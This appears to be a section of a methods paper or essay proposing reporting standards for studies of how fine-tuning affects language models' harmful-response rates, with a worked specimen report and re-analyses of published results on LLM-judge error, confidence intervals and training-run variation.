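A fine-tuning safety study should use two reporting checklists from medicine, STROBE and STARD, because it is a cohort study that detects its outcome with a diagnostic test. STROBE (2007) has 22 items for observational studies, including cohort studies. Under it, researchers should report the number of outcome events in each group, put unadjusted estimates beside adjusted ones, and discuss the likely direction and size of any bias. STARD, revised in 2015, has 30 items for studies of diagnostic tests. These include the full table of test results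 against the reference standard, whether the researchers chose the cut-off in advance, and whether the people who assessed the reference standard knew the test result. A fine-tuning study should also report results from repeated runs with different random seeds, which neither checklist includes because epidemiologists can't repeat an exposure in this way.

Government bodies began to publish advice in 2026. In January, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, announced a draft guide with one of its three parts on analysis and reporting. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It tells outside evaluators to validate judges against human judgements on a representative sample, use power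 analysis where possible, report uncertainty, and keep logs of the judge's work as well as the model's.

This is good advice, but the document excludes refusal testing, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results, all of which are part of fine-tuning safety studies. The International Network also recommends using the same grader for every model, so that differences in grading don't affect the comparison. Using the same grader is necessary, but it may not be enough after fine-tuning.

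*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), comes closer to a general reporting list. It includes the judge's prompt and version, the extent of human auditing, confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, and any relationship between the evaluator and the developer. It also lists using a language model to count refusals as a possible source of systematic error, but does not mention that this error can differ between the two models being compared.

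Two other standards have narrower aims. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for how developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, including how the results inform decisions. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template for reporting the context of an evaluation, based on a survey of 28 earlier works.

### A minimum report

Nine items would let a reader find, and often undo, the errors that matter most after fine-tuning.

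The report should begin with the definition of a harmful response, including any cut-off, and the judge's exact version and prompt. The version matters because companies update models under the same name, and the prompt matters because Zhang's experiment showed that rewording it could nearly triple one model's flagged rate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* adds that developers can exploit such noise, for example by keeping whichever wording makes their model look best. A dated record of the wording, made before the test, rules this out. The report should also include the settings used to generate the responses, because the chat template and system prompt greatly changed the results of Beyer and colleagues.

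The study should then report the raw counts for both models, so readers can see whether a ratio depends on three responses or three hundred. A paired table adds how many prompts led to harm from both models, from only one, or from neither. It takes little work to produce, and readers can't reconstruct it from the totals. Reporting the verdict on every prompt is even better, and researchers can do this with prompt numbers, without publishing any harmful text.

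A study should report the change in harm rate as both a difference and a ratio, each with an interval and a note on what the interval covers. An interval for these 400 prompts is narrower than one for all similar prompts, and neither includes variation between training runs. NIST's announcement *New Report* lists confusing different notions of performance as a common fault in benchmark analysis.

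A study should report the judge's error rates separately for each model, based on human labels, and include the counts used to calculate them. Accuracy pooled over both models can be high even when the judge's specificity is lower on one of them. The study should also report either a corrected estimate or a bias analysis that states how large a shift in the judge's error rates would explain the result. The bias analysis is possible even without human labels.

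A study should report how many training runs it used, so that readers know whether its claim is about one model or about a way of training models. It should include every run, since leaving out the odd ones hides the variation that the extra runs were meant to measure. It should also explain how the checkpoint was chosen, because the one with the lowest measured harm rate among 20 equally harmful checkpoints can look 40% safer than it is. Finally, it should report how coherent the outputs are, so that readers can tell a dangerous model from a broken one, and how many harmless requests the model refuses, because a model that refuses everything has a harm rate of zero.

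### A specimen

In the running example, the judge flagged 19 responses before fine-tuning and 29 after. Suppose two people read all 48 without knowing which model wrote each, and confirmed 3 of the 19 and 14 of the 29 as harmful. They also read 100 unflagged responses from each model. The developer trained with five seeds and decided beforehand to release the first. The report could open with this sentence and put the rest in a table: "After fine-tuning, 14 of 400 responses were confirmed as harmful, against 3 of 400 before, a rise of 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 4.7)."

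| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome and settings | Harmful means a score of 4 or 5 on the published five-point guide. 400 prompts, one response each, temperature 0.7, same system prompt for both models |
| Judge | Model name, dated version and full prompt in the appendix, fixed before the test |
| Raw counts | Flagged: 19 before, 29 after. Confirmed harmful: 3 before, 14 after |
| Paired table of confirmed harm | Both models 1, only before 2, only after 13, neither 384 |
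| Change | Difference 2.8 points (0.7 to 4.7), ratio 4.7 (1.4 to 16). Intervals cover the sample of prompts and responses only |
| Judge's specificity | Before: 381 of 397, or 96.0% (93.6% to 97.5%). After: 371 of 386, or 96.1% (93.7% to 97.6%). Both assume few missed harms |
| Judge's sensitivity | 34 of 40 in an earlier validation set, or 85% (71% to 93%). Not measured for each model. No harm found in 100 unflagged responses from each |
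| Corrected estimate | Allowing for missed harm at 85% sensitivity: 0.9% before, 4.1% after, a rise of 3.2 points |
| Bias analysis | The ratio's interval would reach 1 if the judge caught 63% of harmful responses before and 85% after |
| Training runs | Five seeds, all reported: 14, 8, 20, 11 and 15 confirmed harmful responses. Mean 3.4% (2.0% to 4.8%) |
| Checkpoint | Final checkpoint, fixed before training |
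| Coherence and refusals | Responses under five words: 0 before, 2 after. Needless refusals of 200 harmless requests: 12 before, 9 after |

The weakest entry is the judge's sensitivity. Finding no harm in a sample of 100 unflagged responses is still consistent with up to 3% of all unflagged responses being harmful. For the starting model, that would be about 11 missed responses, enough to raise its total to 14 and erase the increase if the judge missed none from the fine-tuned model. Such a large difference in missed responses is unlikely, but the study should make clear that it didn't rule this out.

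Without the human reading, the developer could report only an inconclusive result: flagged responses rose by 2.5 points, with a paired interval from −0.6 to 5.6. Reading 48 responses made the result fairly convincing.

### A small rise: Llama-3.1-8B and school maths

Vishnubhotla and colleagues report that Llama Guard flagged 5.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to 1,840 unsafe prompts before any fine-tuning, and 6.93% after training on the GSM8K maths problems. The model's accuracy on those problems rose from 45.9% to 68.5%. A headline writer could call the increase in flagged responses "36% more harmful responses", although the paper does not.

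The rates correspond to about 94 flagged responses before and 127 or 128 after. The second count is ambiguous because 6.93% of 1,840 isn't a whole number, and reporting raw counts would have prevented this. The difference is 1.8 points, with an unpaired interval from 0.3 to 3.4, and the ratio is 1.36, with an interval from 1.05 to 1.76. Random variation in the responses alone would produce a gap this wide about 2% of the time.

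The two models' separate intervals, 4.2% to 6.2% and 5.9% to 8.2%, overlap, yet the interval for the difference excludes zero. The result also shows why a reader shouldn't compare the models by checking whether their separate intervals overlap. ISED suggests this check, treating overlap as a sign that there may be no statistical reason to prefer one model.

A paired table could have narrowed the interval for the difference considerably. The interval would be 1.2 to 2.4 points if every prompt flagged before fine-tuning was also flagged after, and 0.2 to 3.4 points if none was.

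More precision would not settle the main doubt, which is whether Llama Guard's specificity changed. If the true harm rate stayed the same, a fall of just under two percentage points in specificity would produce the whole measured rise. The judge's false-positive rate rose by more than that when Eiras and colleagues rewrote harmless responses as stories, though their test was small. The fine-tuning paper's results include no human-checked error rates that would show whether specificity changed here.

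Training adds further uncertainty because the figure comes from one checkpoint, which the researchers chose for its accuracy from 20 (four LoRA settings at each of five passes through the data). Choosing on accuracy is sensible and avoids deliberately picking the most harmful checkpoint. But if harm rates varied between training runs with a standard deviation of just 1 point, the interval for the recipe's effect would widen to about −0.7 to 4.3. The result is also one of 16 combinations of model and task in the same table, and a p-value of 0.02 would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 16 comparisons.

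A fair summary would read, "Llama Guard flagged one checkpoint's responses 1.8 percentage points more often (0.3 to 3.4). A two-point change in Llama Guard's false-positive rate would explain this, and the direction of the difference varied between benchmarks." People could settle much of the doubt by reading the roughly 220 flagged responses, which would take about a working day at two minutes each.

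### A large rise: from 0% to 83%

Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on 256 examples and tested it on HEx-PHI, the set of harmful instructions from the 2023 experiment. The judge, GPT-4o mini, flagged none of its responses. After they fine-tuned the model on 100 random Alpaca examples, the judge flagged 83.0%. In the paper's main results, the figure for the same kind of training is 85.7%, averaged over two seeds.

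If the test used all 330 instructions, the counts are 0 and about 274. The difference is 83 percentage points, with an interval from 78 to 87. The ratio is undefined because the earlier rate is 0, but dividing the low end of the later rate's interval by the high end of the earlier rate's interval gives nearly 70.

Small judge errors can't explain a change this large. Suppose GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged half of all the harmless responses after fine-tuning, which would make it a dreadful judge. Then even with perfect sensitivity, the true harm rate would have to be

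(0.83 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 66%

to produce the flagged rate. An error in the starting rate wouldn't help much either. If the judge caught only half of the harmful responses before fine-tuning, finding none in 330 would still limit the true rate to about 1.8%.

An extreme failure of the judge is still conceivable. The paper reports no human check of the judge, and the fine-tuned model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 52.5%, so the training damaged more than its refusals. If the model had begun to produce gibberish, the judge might have flagged all of it, as Llama Guard flagged single letters. This is less likely because Alpaca's answers are ordinary prose. A similar model with more safety training also got worse on a second benchmark, StrongREJECT, where the share of requests it handled safely fell from 90.5% to 47.0%. Reading 30 randomly chosen flagged responses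 would nearly settle whether the judge failed this way. If all 30 were harmful, at least 90% of the flags would probably be correct, and the harm rate would be at least 75%.

The description of the training matters far more here than the judge's errors. The 83% comes from full fine-tuning, which changes all the model's parameters. With LoRA and the same number of examples, the rate was 24.5%. For the ordinary Llama model without the extra safety training, LoRA on 100 examples lowered the rate from 6.2% to 2.4%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 75.4%. If a report left out the training method, the claim that "100 harmless examples broke the model's safety" would be true for full fine-tuning but wrong for LoRA, which many developers use.

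### Objections to a stricter standard

Human labels take time and money. For the released model in the specimen, two people each read 248 responses, which takes about 17 hours in total at two minutes a response. Checking the flagged responses from the other four runs adds several more hours. A company can easily spare that time, but a student with a deadline may not be able to. The International Network leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should put first. For fine-tuning studies of rare harms, the flagged responses from both models seem the best place to start, because false alarms distort the results most when harms are rare.

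The minimum number of labels should be higher for rarer harms. Arawjo's software does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, which is a reasonable minimum for fairly common outcomes. But in the running example, a random sample of 15 responses from the fine-tuned model would include no harmful ones 54% of the time.

A more serious problem is that somebody has to read the responses. Reading about child abuse or suicide for hours can distress people, and a good answer to a question about pathogens is dangerous in itself. Researchers can limit the exposure by having people read only the flagged responses and a modest sample of the rest. They can also let readers skip topics, keep sessions short, and give the most dangerous topics to a few experts who already work with them. If they leave a topic out of the human check, they should say so, because the judge's error rates on that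 topic will be unknown. For publication, ISED recommends withholding details that would help attackers and sharing them only with trusted parties, and the specimen doesn't require publishing any harmful responses.

Some statisticians will worry more about false precision, because a corrected rate looks authoritative even when the correction is bad. Fiedler's biology comparison shows that a bad correction can be worse than none. But Arawjo warns researchers never to run statistical tests directly on a judge's raw scores, and demonstrates a spurious finding from a judge whose agreement with humans was "substantial". Both warnings are right, so the specimen puts raw, confirmed and corrected figures side by side to show how much of the result comes from the correction. If the correction changes the direction of the result, the study should not claim a direction.

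The strongest argument against a strict standard is that it could hide real harms. A small team that finds an alarming change might delay publication for months to collect labels, or give up. Reviewers could use a missing item to dismiss a result they dislike. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small datasets can reveal a large effect with few resources, and that machine learning has often progressed despite flawed measurements. ISED adds that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming. These are good reasons to have the standard limit how strong a claim can be without blocking publication, since raw counts with a plain warning are better than no report.

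### A lighter tier for large effects

When the rise is very large, most of the nine items can't change the conclusion. A simple test can identify such cases:

flagged rate after × share of those flags that people confirm > flagged rate before / judge's sensitivity before

The left side counts only confirmed harm, so the true rate after fine-tuning is at least that high. The right side assumes that every flag on the starting model was correct, so the true rate before can't be higher. To allow for chance, researchers should use the low end of the interval for the confirmed share, the high end for the flagged rate before fine-tuning, and a pessimistic guess at sensitivity.

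The result from Guo and colleagues would pass easily if 30 flagged responses all proved harmful. The left side would be 75%, and the right side would be about 2% even if the judge had missed half of the harmful responses before fine-tuning. With the same check, the 2023 result in which fine-tuning on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harm rate from 5.5% to 31.8% would also pass, but by a smaller margin. The left side would be 29%. The interval for the original rate extends to 8.5%, so the right side would be 17% if GPT-4 had missed half of the harmful responses before fine-tuning. The result would fail only if GPT-4 had missed more than about 70% of them.

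The maths result would need the full report. To pass the test, even with perfect sensitivity, the low end of the interval for its confirmed share would have to exceed about 90%. The running example fails even without an allowance for chance, at 3.5% against 5.6%, because most of the starting model's flags were false alarms and the test counts them as real.

A study that passes could report the outcome definition, judge version, settings, raw counts, number of training runs, a coherence check and what a reading of 30 flagged responses from the fine-tuned model found. It could leave out the paired table, the separate error rates and the correction. With this shorter report, it could claim that harm rose substantially in the model tested, but not that it rose by 83 points instead of 70, or that one mitigation method beat another by three points.

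Any claim that fine-tuning did no damage should come with the full report. A small prompt set, a judge that misses harm, or a high rate of false alarms can each make two models look alike, so a developer could get that result even if fine-tuning made the model less safe.
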